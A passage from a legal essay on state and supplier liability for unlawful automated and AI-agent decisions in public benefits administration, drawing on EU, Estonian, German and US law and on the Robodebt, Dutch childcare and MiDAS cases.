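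In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve the software's result. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, had given a bank a poor score for a customer, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the customer's legal protection, because SCHUFA could deny making a decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

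*SCHUFA* concerned two companies, but its reasoning also applies well to an agent and an official within one authority. If the official approves nearly everything the agent proposes, the agent's proposal largely determines the result. The Estonian text depends on a similar distinction, since it applies to decisions made without a person's "direct intervention". If a court accepted a click of approval as intervention, authorities could automate discretionary decisions without any special law.

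In November 2025 the European Commission proposed redrafting Article 22 as a list of cases in which the law permits automated decisions. The proposal would also make clear that a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a person could have made that decision. Public authorities would gain little from these changes, because they would still need authorisation in EU or national law.

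### Applying these rules to an AI agent

Estonia's act is meant to be technology-neutral, according to the Riigikogu, so it covers an AI agent as well as a program that calculates tax. But its main distinction, between decisions that involve discretion and those that don't, works much better for programs with fixed rules than for AI agents.

A benefit for single parents might end when the parent shares a household with a partner. Once the authority establishes this, it has no discretion and must end the benefit, but it first has to interpret "shares a household". If it uses a fixed-rule program, somebody has to turn the phrase into a test, such as two adults registered at the same address for six months, which lawyers can read and challenge in court. An AI agent can instead go through the letters and bank statements in the file and conclude that the parent lives with someone. It may give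 weight to a shared phone contract in one file and ignore one in the next.

Under the committee's text, neither system needs a special law. The ministry had good reasons for dropping undefined legal concepts, and the change does little harm as long as people write the tests. With an AI agent, however, the change lets software do some of the most contestable work in a benefits office without parliament having considered it. Parliament could prevent this by requiring a special law whenever software interprets a statutory term without a written test. Finland already limits automated decisions to those based on rules people have drawn up in advance.

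The argument that discretion lies in the guidelines also weakens, because an agent given the same guidelines as officials may apply them differently to files that are alike in every relevant way. Suppose the authority runs one hardship application fifty times and the agent refuses it six times. An applicant who got one of those six refusals would have been refused by chance, which is not a reason the law allows an authority to rely on. Officials are inconsistent too, but nobody can prove it by having an official repeat the same decision fifty times. An applicant's lawyer could ask a court to order that test for an agent.

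Estonian law requires an authority to state the considerations on which it based a discretionary decision. A fixed-rule program can print the rule it applied, but an AI agent's written reasons may not match how it reached the result. Where only one outcome is lawful, the court can check the income against the limit itself, so poor reasons do limited harm. Where several outcomes are lawful, the court leaves the choice to the authority and reviews how the authority made it, relying mostly on the stated reasons. Parliament should therefore be slower to allow AI agents in discretionary decisions than fixed-rule programs, even where an agent makes fewer mistakes on average.

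A public authority needs a legal basis for the steps its software takes as well as for the resulting decision. Before a fixed-rule program is used, a lawyer can list every register it will query and check that the law permits each query, but an agent chooses its queries as it runs. An agent that looks into a health register to explain a gap in someone's income may reach the right answer through an unlawful query. The authority could prevent this by not giving the agent access to that register.

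A court can still annul an agent's decision, because it can judge whether the decision complies with the law without understanding the model. It is harder for an authority to know in advance whether a court will uphold its decisions.

### The benefits example

All 4,000 decisions were unlawful because the authority could stop the benefit only if a household's income exceeded the limit, and €1,500 a month was below it. Each household could ask a court to annul the decision, even if the authority had tested the agent carefully.

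Whether the authority could use the agent depends on the benefits law. If the benefit must end as soon as income passes the limit, the authority has no discretion and would need no special law under the Estonian committee's text. If the authority may keep paying in cases of hardship, it would need a special law. Without that law, it would have had no right to use the agent to stop any benefit, even for households whose income was over the limit.

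A hearing would probably have prevented most of the harm. Almost anyone who read a message asking them to confirm that their household earned €18,000 a month would have replied quickly. If the authority did not hold a hearing, the omission could clearly have affected the outcome, which gives the household a second ground for annulment.

In the example, the authority finds the mistake and repays the arrears. Suppose it had denied the mistake instead, and only 1,000 households had objected within 30 days. A person would have had to decide their appeals, and one official deciding ten a day would have needed 100 working days. The other 3,000 decisions would have remained binding, although unlawful, unless the authority withdrew them or a court accepted a late challenge. Households that did not recognise the message about their benefit as a formal decision would have been most likely to miss the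 deadline.

Annulment restores the benefit from the day it stopped. For the evictions and the interest, the families have to bring a claim for compensation.

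## Compensation from the state

The doctrine of sovereign immunity, under which nobody can sue a state without its consent, once made it almost impossible to sue states for damages. Most states have since consented to some claims, usually on conditions that assume an official caused the harm. Estonia's conditions work tolerably well when software caused the harm, but the American ones often leave the injured person without compensation.

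### Estonia's State Liability Act

Under the Riigikogu's *State Liability Act* (2001), people can claim compensation if a public authority violated their rights by exercising public power unlawfully. They do not have to identify a careless official. The authority pays for damage that its staff cause, and the official normally owes the injured person nothing. The authority can claim the money back from the official only if the official was at fault.

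Under the version of the act in force until the end of 2024, however, claimants can get compensation only for damage that they could not have prevented, and cannot undo, by having the decision repealed or a proper one issued. If software stops a parent's benefit in March and she loses her home but complains only in December, the authority can argue that a prompt challenge would have prevented the loss.

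The role of fault depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | When the authority must pay |
|---|---|
| Direct financial loss, such as loan interest or moving costs | Unless even full diligence could not have prevented the damage |
| Lost income | As above, but the authority also escapes if it proves that it was not at fault |
| Non-material harm, such as distress | Only if the authority was at fault and the harm is of a listed kind, such as damage to health, dignity, private life or reputation |

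A court can also reduce the compensation, for instance because the damage was hard to foresee or the claimant contributed to it.

The diligence defence will probably cause the most argument over AI agents. Under the act, it covers damage that full diligence could not have prevented. An authority can correctly argue that no amount of testing finds every error in a language model, but it can nearly always prevent this kind of damage by having a person check the file before payments stop. On that reading, the defence should seldom succeed. A court might instead expect only the diligence that is practicable for an authority processing thousands of files, and then damage caused by a well-tested agent could go uncompensated.

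For lost income, the burden of proof falls on the authority, which is sensible because it holds the test reports and logs. If nobody was careless, the authority may well meet that burden. Compensation for distress is even harder to get. A parent who spends six months afraid of losing her home gets nothing for the fear itself unless it fits the list, most likely as damage to her health.

The act is more generous to people whose money the state has taken than to people from whom it has withheld money. A person can demand the return of money that an authority received without a legal basis, with interest at 6% a year, even if no one was at fault. Someone who paid €1,000 they did not owe and waited two years would get €1,120. This rule gives no interest on arrears to a household whose benefit was stopped, because the household paid the authority nothing.

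### Germany's missing official

Section 839 of the German Civil Code makes officials liable if they intentionally or negligently breach a duty they owe to the injured person. Article 34 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, then transfers that liability to the state. Because the state's liability derives from the official's, a claim in principle requires that an official did something wrong.

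Courts have softened the fault requirement in § 839 of the German Civil Code. Claimants need not name the official responsible, and they can rely on an office being badly organised instead of on one person's mistake. In a case about an AI agent, they would look for fault by the people who chose it, tested it or handled complaints about it. If all of those people did their jobs properly, § 839 offers no compensation, even if the decision was clearly unlawful.

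The section limits claims in two other ways. An official who was merely negligent is not liable if the injured person can get compensation elsewhere, so the authority might tell a household to seek compensation from the supplier first. People who carelessly failed to challenge the decision in time also lose their claim.

Decades ago, German courts had to decide whether the state owes compensation when a traffic light fails and no official may be at fault. A defect can show green to drivers on two crossing roads without anyone having been careless. The Federal Court of Justice refused compensation for such an accident in 1970. In 1986 it allowed a claim, but only because a statute in North Rhine-Westphalia required authorities to pay for unlawful measures regardless of fault, and the court treated the green light as a measure.

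The federal parliament tried to solve the problem for the whole country with its State Liability Act of 1981, which covered technical devices that exercised public power independently in place of people. A device's failure counted as a breach of duty if the same failure by a person would have been one. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the act down in 1982 because the federation had no power to legislate on state liability. A constitutional amendment gave it that power in 1994, but parliament has never passed a replacement.

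The 1981 clause is still a good model. Under it, a judge would only have to decide whether a clerk who read a yearly income as a monthly one would have breached a duty, which is easy to answer. The judge would not need to decide whether an agent can be careless or whether anyone supervised it badly. The clause also puts into law the principle Ayres and Balkin defend, that nobody should owe less care because software has replaced a person.

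### When the authority breaks EU law

Since *Francovich* (1991), EU member states have had to compensate people for losses caused by the state's breaches of EU law. The Court of Justice set out the conditions in *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996). The rule the state broke must be meant to give individuals rights, the breach must be "sufficiently serious", and it must have directly caused the loss.

A breach is sufficiently serious if the state manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion. Judges consider how clear the rule was, how much discretion it left, and whether the mistake was intentional or excusable. If the authority had little or no discretion, the breach alone may be enough. The Court did not allow national law to add a separate requirement of fault, so a claimant can win without identifying a person who was at fault. Intention and excuses still affect the outcome,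 but judges consider them as part of the state's conduct as a whole.

This test would help someone if the authority used an agent to make fully automated decisions without the legal authorisation that the GDPR requires. It would do little for a household if the authority had that authorisation but got the household's income wrong, because most benefits are based on national law.

The household might do better under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for harm from unlawful handling of their personal data and also applies to public authorities. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that liability requires fault, but that the organisation is presumed to be at fault unless it proves that it was not responsible. Earlier that year, the court had ruled that people can claim for non-material harm, however minor, if they prove that they suffered it.

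The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and an agent that records €18,000 a year as €18,000 a month has created inaccurate data. An Estonian parent could therefore argue that the GDPR entitles her to compensation for her distress, even though the State Liability Act would give her none. An authority would reply that the GDPR is not a general law on bad decisions. The parent's argument seems stronger when a wrong figure about her caused the whole loss, as it did here.

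### The United States: an employee, and not a policy choice

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government for the negligent or wrongful acts of its employees if local law would make a private person liable. The act does not cover negligence by government contractors. It also does not allow strict liability, as the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom.

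An AI agent is not an employee, so a claimant has to identify a person who was negligent, such as the manager who approved the agent without proper tests. The discretionary-function exception may then bar the claim. The government is immune if the employee's conduct involved a choice of a kind that policy considerations can influence, even if the employee abused that discretion. How much to spend on testing and how many errors to accept in return for faster decisions look very much like policy choices.

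The exception does not apply when an employee ignored a specific instruction. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine alleged that federal regulators had licensed the vaccine without the required data. The Supreme Court let the case continue because the regulators had no discretion to skip a mandatory step. By the same reasoning, the government would be exposed to claims if staff skipped a test on 500 real files that every agent was required to pass, but probably not if the rule said only that agents must be "adequately tested".

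An authority could therefore gain immunity for some mistakes by automating the work. If a clerk misreads a pay slip, the exception would not protect the government from a claim, because the clerk has made no policy choice. If an agent misreads the same slip, the only human conduct to complain about may be the decision on testing, which the exception can cover.

The clerk's victim might lose anyway, since no private person decides who gets a federal benefit and courts may find no private equivalent. Suing the officials has not worked well either. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), James Chilicky and two others had lost their disability benefits during a series of harsh reviews. After the government restored the benefits with arrears, the three sought damages from officials for what they had suffered in the meantime. The Supreme Court refused to allow the claim because Congress had created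 an elaborate system of appeals and had not included such damages.

American states have their own immunity, which can protect them even from paying arrears. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a federal court could not order Illinois to pay benefits it had wrongly withheld. A claimant then depends on what the state's own laws and courts allow.

### Three failures at scale

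No state has yet had to compensate thousands of people for an AI agent's decisions, so the closest evidence comes from older automated systems. In each of the three cases below, the state paid the compensation with public money.

| Case | First harm | First compensation beyond ordinary refunds | What forced the state to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | 2022, after 7 years | A class action, then documents from a public inquiry |
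| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | From 2005 | Widespread from 2021, after up to 16 years | Journalists, a parliamentary inquiry and political pressure |
| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013 | 2024, after about 11 years | A class action and a ruling on the state constitution |

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government searched for overpaid benefits by taking people's yearly income from tax records and dividing it evenly across the fortnights of the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income for the second half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If she could not explain the difference, the government demanded repayment and could take the money from her tax refund or bank account.

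The Australian government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). During that class action, the government admitted that debts based only on income averaging had no proper legal basis. It had refunded A$707.9 million by the time it settled in 2020. The settlement added A$112 million including legal costs, or less than A$300 on average for each of the roughly 394,000 people entitled to a share.

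Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, thought the claimants had good prospects of getting their money back through unjust enrichment, which does not require carelessness. He considered the negligence claim weak because he doubted that the government owed them a duty of care. He said ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they had known it was unlawful. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* dates the payments to 2022.

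A royal commission's report of July 2023 came with thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. Citing this new evidence, two claimants sought to reopen the settlement on the ground of misfeasance in public office. This tort requires that an official knew the conduct was unlawful and likely to do harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation.

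Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved the new agreement in June 2026 and called the Robodebt scheme "a fiasco in public administration". People who had repaid unlawful debts can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others can take A$1,000 if they show that they suffered a loss. Those with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The fixed payments should be complete by February 2027 and the rest by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Only about 116,000 people had registered, and administering the payments may cost the government up to A$60 million.

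Few individuals have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people investigated engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The commission found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet and that Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer either to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation were not admissible in a criminal case.

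The larger payment would be difficult to repeat after an AI agent's mistake, because it depended on what officials knew. If an agent misreads pay slips and nobody notices, officials don't know about the error until complaints arrive. Beach considered the claim stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known and the government continued anyway.

One unlawful method had produced all the Robodebt victims' debts, so a single case could settle whether the debts were valid. If an agent made a different mistake in each file, thousands of people might each have to prove the mistake in their own file.

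### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software caused only part of the harm in the Netherlands. The tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters or demanded back a whole year's childcare benefit because of a small error, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. A self-learning risk model, which at one time used nationality as a factor, helped select applications for checks. Officials then decided the cases, applying the law in an all-or-nothing way that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

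The courts had long sided with the authority, so compensation came through the political process. Journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the practice, and a parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020. The government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021. Parents do not have to prove that an official was at fault or that they lost that much.

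Even so, the scheme has been slow and expensive. By the end of 2025 it had cost about €6.9 billion and recognised 43,753 parents, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. Only about €1.7 billion of that was compensation under the flat payment and the full assessment that follows it. The rest includes debt relief, other support and administration. Parents received €40,400 on average once their assessment was complete.

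An initial quick check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. They make up about a third of all recognised victims. Courts set the compensation body a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. Its delays have led to further litigation and penalty payments.

NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that about 70,000 people had applied by October 2026 and that the budget was approaching €12 billion. The government aims to finish the financial side by the end of 2027. One foundation that handles claims for additional losses was completing around 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The government now looks likely to miss the 2027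 deadline, and each year of delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

The flat payment spared parents a legal dispute over the first €30,000. Most of the delay now concerns losses above that amount, where somebody has to work out what each family lost and why. A state that used an AI agent would have to do the same work, and good logs would shorten only the part concerning the original decision.

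### MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system checked unemployment benefit claims for fraud by comparing them with employers' records. It sent questionnaires about any discrepancy, often to online accounts that people no longer used, and could automatically rule that a claim was fraudulent if nobody replied in time. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

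The state reviewed some 22,000 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. The error rate was lower, at 44%, in cases where staff had taken some part, but an authority could hardly defend a procedure that got nearly half its findings of guilt wrong. The state refunded about $21 million.

Refunds did not cover the bankruptcies and ruined credit records. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the state had seized, brought a class action in 2015. The state argued first that he had sued too late and then that he could not claim damages at all. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution, and that ordinary immunity did not block such claims. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final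 approval in early 2024.

*Bauserman* is encouraging for people harmed by AI agents because the claim was about procedure. The state had taken property without adequate notice or a hearing, and it did not matter whether a person or a program had taken it. The claimants did not have to prove what an official was thinking, as those in the second Robodebt case did. But the ruling concerns one state's constitution, and the court reached it by a one-vote majority.

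Other claimants sued officials and three companies that had worked on MiDAS: Fast Enterprises, SAS Institute and CSG Government Solutions. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the due-process claims against the officials, but the claimants did not win a damages award from the officials or the companies. A particular false accusation is hard to trace to a company that supplied one part of a system or helped to manage the project, especially when the state decided how to use the results. Contractors may also argue that they share the government's immunity.

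### The benefits example

In Estonia, the 4,000 households recover their arrears by having the decisions repealed, but they have to claim their further losses of €4.8 million as damages. Suppose the average further loss of €1,200 consists of €900 in loan interest and moving costs and €300 in wages lost while looking for somewhere to live. Direct losses then total €3.6 million and lost income €1.2 million.

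The authority would probably have to pay the €3.6 million. It could avoid this only by showing that full diligence would not have prevented the damage, but a trial on a few hundred files, or a message asking households to confirm their income, would very likely have prevented it. If the authority had run such a trial and the error had not appeared, it might prove that it was not at fault and avoid paying the €1.2 million. It might also pay less to households that ignored a clear notice, or nothing if a prompt challenge would have averted the whole loss. Almost nobody would receive compensation for distress under the State Liability Act.

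If the authority were a US federal agency, the households could recover their arrears through appeals under the benefits law, but they would probably receive none of the €4.8 million. To claim that money from the government, they would have to identify a negligent employee, show that a private person could be liable for something equivalent to stopping a benefit, and avoid the discretionary-function exception. *Chilicky* suggests that suing the officials would also fail. If a state ran the benefit, even the arrears might depend on that state's law, though in Michigan the households could argue that the state had taken their benefits without a proper hearing.

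Parliament or Congress could still decide to pay. A minimum payment of €30,000, as in the Dutch scheme, would cost €120 million for the 4,000 households, 25 times their further losses. The Dutch parents had usually lost far more, so a sensible scheme would set a lower figure. Paying each household €1,200 would cost €4.8 million, equal to their total further losses, and no household would have to prove its loss. However, the families who had lost their homes would be badly undercompensated.

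## Claims against suppliers: EU product liability and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

People who cannot recover their losses from the state may turn to the company that built or sold the AI agent. They usually have no contract with that company, so they need a rule that makes it liable without one. The EU revised its product liability rules in 2024. In 2025 it abandoned the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove that someone's carelessness with AI had harmed them. The product liability rules help people who suffer injury or property damage, but a person whose benefit payments stop usually suffers neither.

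### Software as a product

The EU has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether the original rules covered software. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether a customer installs it, uses it in the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

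The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. However, an AI system counts as a new product if an update or continued learning substantially changes it. An agent that a ministry bought in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update in 2027.

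The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover a government web page that states the wrong income limit. A supplier might argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also just information. That argument is weak if an agent acts on its own output, but stronger if a chatbot only answers questions.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into an agent it sells is still liable for defects in that software.

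It is less clear whether an authority that writes its own agent is liable as a manufacturer. Someone who develops a product for their own use can be a manufacturer, but the directive covers only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity. Stopping a benefit is an exercise of public power and hardly a commercial activity, so the authority would probably not be liable.

### What counts as a defect

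Suppose a city buys an AI agent to schedule nurses' home visits. The agent reads "insulin daily" as "insulin weekly", and a diabetic patient ends up in hospital.

An agent is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers, among other things, the agent's instructions, its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning and the other products connected to it. A warning that the agent can make mistakes does not make it safe. The release of a better model does not prove that the older one was defective.

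The supplier cannot avoid liability by blaming what the agent learned after the sale. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from an update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the supplier replaced the model in March and the scheduling errors began in April, it is liable for defects in the new version.

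The test for a defect concerns safety, not how well the product works. An agent that takes a month to process a form may be useless without being defective. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) criticises the directive for keeping this focus.

A supplier can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge of the time. Member states may exclude this defence for some types of product. The defence should not help with a misread dosage, because engineers know that language models misread documents and can test for this error. It might succeed for a kind of failure that no researcher had yet described.

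### Evidence, presumptions and defendants

The patient must prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them, but she does not have to show that anyone was careless. The directive eases her burden of proof in several ways.

She first needs enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the visit schedule and her medical records. The court must then order the supplier to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, to the extent necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the supplier to present technical material in an understandable form, and can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them.

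The court presumes that the agent was defective if the supplier does not disclose the evidence, or if the patient shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The directive's introduction gives the example of a product without the logging functions that the law requires, so omitting them could make it easier for the patient to win.

The court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. It can also presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her allegation is likely to be true. She does not have to explain how the model works. The supplier can rebut all these presumptions.

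The patient can choose between several defendants. If the supplier built the agent on another company's model, she can sue the supplier for the whole product and the model company for a defective component. Each can be liable for the full amount, and they can settle their shares between themselves. The model company has a defence if the error came from the supplier's design or instructions, for example a badly written prompt. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or authorised representative. If no responsible company in the EU can be found, she can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month.

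The law firm Covington (2025) expects the changes to lead to more claims. Bertolini is more sceptical, because the 1985 rules produced few cases and even fewer successful ones, and the new directive still requires a defect. The new rules on evidence look like an improvement for a patient with a serious injury, but a claim for a few hundred euros may still cost more to bring than it is worth.

### Why a stopped benefit falls outside the directive

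The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health. It also covers the loss of data not used professionally, and damage to property other than the defective product itself, unless the owner uses that property only for work. A claimant can recover financial losses that follow from one of these harms, such as the wages the diabetic patient lost while she was in hospital.

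Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from such harm, is not enough for a claim. If the same misreading of a document stops a benefit instead of an insulin visit, most of the resulting losses are purely economic.

| Loss after an agent wrongly stops a benefit | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Interest on a loan to pay the rent | No |
| Moving costs after an eviction | No |
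| Wages lost while looking for a home | No |
| Distress without a medical diagnosis | No |
| Treatment and lost wages because of medically recognised depression | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused the illness |

Lawyers usually defend this exclusion by pointing out that financial losses can spread almost without limit. A fault in a payroll system might delay 100,000 salaries, and each late salary might cause a missed payment to someone else. The argument is weaker for benefits, because the authority has a list of the households that receive them and can estimate how much they depend on the money.

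Member states may not add pure economic loss to their product liability rules, because the Product Liability Directive sets a maximum as well as a minimum level of protection. They can still allow compensation for it under other rules, such as state liability or a separate law on operators of AI agents.

### Transposition in Estonia and elsewhere

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many started late. About a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain as having no known public progress by mid-year. Estonia expected a government proposal to reach parliament in September.

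Estonian law already treats computer software as a product, so a delay in transposing the directive would matter less there on that point than in some other countries. Estonia would still lack the new rules on disclosure, presumptions and updates. An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Someone who loses money because the state missed the deadline may also have a *Francovich* claim against the state.

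### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a proposal to make claims under national fault rules easier to prove. It did not limit the kinds of harm and left national law to determine which losses a claimant could recover, so it could have helped people with purely financial losses. It covered claims against organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

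The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let courts order a company or authority to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, a category that includes systems for assessing benefits. A person whose own request for the evidence had failed could have sought an order before suing if they had facts that made a claim plausible. If a defendant ignored the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

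The proposal's other main tool was a presumption about causation. Suppose a supplier trained a benefits agent on poor data, the agent misread a family's income, and the family was evicted. The family would have to show that the poor training caused the misreading and that the misreading caused the eviction. The presumption covered only the first link.

To benefit from it, the family had to meet three conditions:

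- The supplier had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the kind of harm the family suffered. For a high-risk system, this meant a breach of the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, human oversight or accuracy.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the agent's output. Poor training data could meet this condition, but a failure to file a document with a regulator could not.
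- The agent's output had caused the family's loss.

For a high-risk system, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the family could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the connection. For other systems, it applied only if the court found that proof would be excessively difficult. A private person who only used an agent as intended was largely exempt from the presumption. Any defendant could rebut it, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the output.

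The family therefore had to prove carelessness before it could benefit from the presumption of causation, unless the defendant had defied a disclosure order. Bertolini considers this benefit small compared with what the claimant still had to prove. That seems right, and the disclosure rule was probably more useful to claimants than the presumption.

### Whether the proposal reached the state

The Commission wrote in its explanatory memorandum that the directive "may be applicable with respect to state liability", but the proposed articles would have applied only to "non-contractual fault-based civil law claims". State liability fits that description better in some countries than in others.

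German claims against the state, which start from an official's fault, would have fitted the proposed directive fairly well. In Estonia, state liability is a matter of public law, and an authority can owe compensation for direct financial loss even when it is not at fault. A claimant there would have had trouble bringing the case within the directive, but would also have needed it less. The Commission could have avoided the uncertainty by mentioning public authorities in the article on scope.

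The proposal also excluded cases in which a person made the decision after AI software had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that tracing harm to a person's act is no harder in these cases than when no AI is involved. This reasoning holds if an official has studied the file, but if the official merely approved what the software proposed, a family may need the authority's records as much as if the software had made the decision itself.

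### The withdrawal

In its work programme of 11 February 2025, the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" and would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that the Commission confirmed the decision in July. It formally withdrew the proposal in October.

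Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that governments had shown little interest in the AI Liability Directive from the start, and that some people doubted the EU needed it once the product liability rules covered software. In May 2025, the European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary and asked for its rejection, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Business respondents to the Commission's earlier consultation had accepted some easing of claimants' burden of proof but warned against shifting all of it to defendants.

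Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, told Euronews that the withdrawal was a "strategic mistake". In 2024 he had acknowledged that the proposal overlapped with the product liability rules, but he thought those rules left enough loopholes to justify a second directive. One large loophole is pure economic loss, which the product rules do not cover, so the claim that the two laws duplicated each other is not convincing for benefits cases.

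Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued that member states would have applied the directive "in different ways". The criticism is fair, because the directive let each country keep its own definition of fault, but it is a poor reason to have no EU rule. Member states now apply 27 sets of fault rules without any common help for claimants. Her argument better supports replacing the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

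The timing also caused suspicion, because the announcement came just after a Paris summit at which the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Tiemo Wölken, a German social democrat in the Parliament, sued the Commission for documents about the decision.

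The Commission said it would draw lessons from the negotiations. The European Parliament's account of the proposal ends with the withdrawal and does not mention a replacement.

### Two alternatives from the Parliament's studies

Two studies for the Parliament concluded that the proposal needed major changes. Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, criticised the Commission for examining too few options and not fully analysing the costs and benefits of strict liability. Hacker wanted the rules to also cover general-purpose AI models and other software, and to combine fault liability with strict liability. The study recommended a regulation on software liability instead of a directive on AI. According to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, the study also recommended covering pure economic loss and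 discrimination, which would have addressed the main gap for people who lose benefits.

Bertolini went further in 2025 and argued for strict liability for all high-risk AI systems. In Bertolini's view, keeping the Commission's proposal unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it, because a weak law would make a better one harder to pass.

Bertolini is mainly concerned that victims often cannot find out what went wrong. In one example, a man driving with AI-controlled prosthetic arms leaves the road and dies. He may have made a mistake, the arms may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have maintained them badly. Making several companies jointly liable does not solve this, because a court must first establish that each of them is liable.

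Bertolini would therefore let the victim claim from a single operator, the person or organisation that controls the system and benefits from its use. Only an extraordinary outside event, or possibly the victim's own recklessness, would release the operator from liability. The operator could insure itself and then claim against the companies that contributed to the harm.

This would suit public authorities well because they can spread the cost across all taxpayers. A legislature would still have to decide whether the rule covers purely financial losses. An authority would also recover little from its supplier if it had given up most of its rights in the contract.

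### Liability caps and indemnities

A liability cap limits what one party to a contract must pay the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's liability to outsiders, such as families who sue an authority. The contract should state whether the cap applies to the indemnity. If a €300,000 cap does apply, a supplier that promised to cover every claim may have to pay only €300,000.

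A contractual cap on liability generally binds only the parties to the contract. The Product Liability Directive also bars a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person for the losses the directive covers. Estonian law does not enforce a cap between an authority and its supplier if the breach was intentional, and a court can refuse to apply an unreasonable limit. Most mistakes by AI agents do not involve an intentional breach by the supplier, so the cap will often apply.

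Model companies limit their own liability in much the same way. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but that does not help an authority whose agent wrongly stops someone's benefits.

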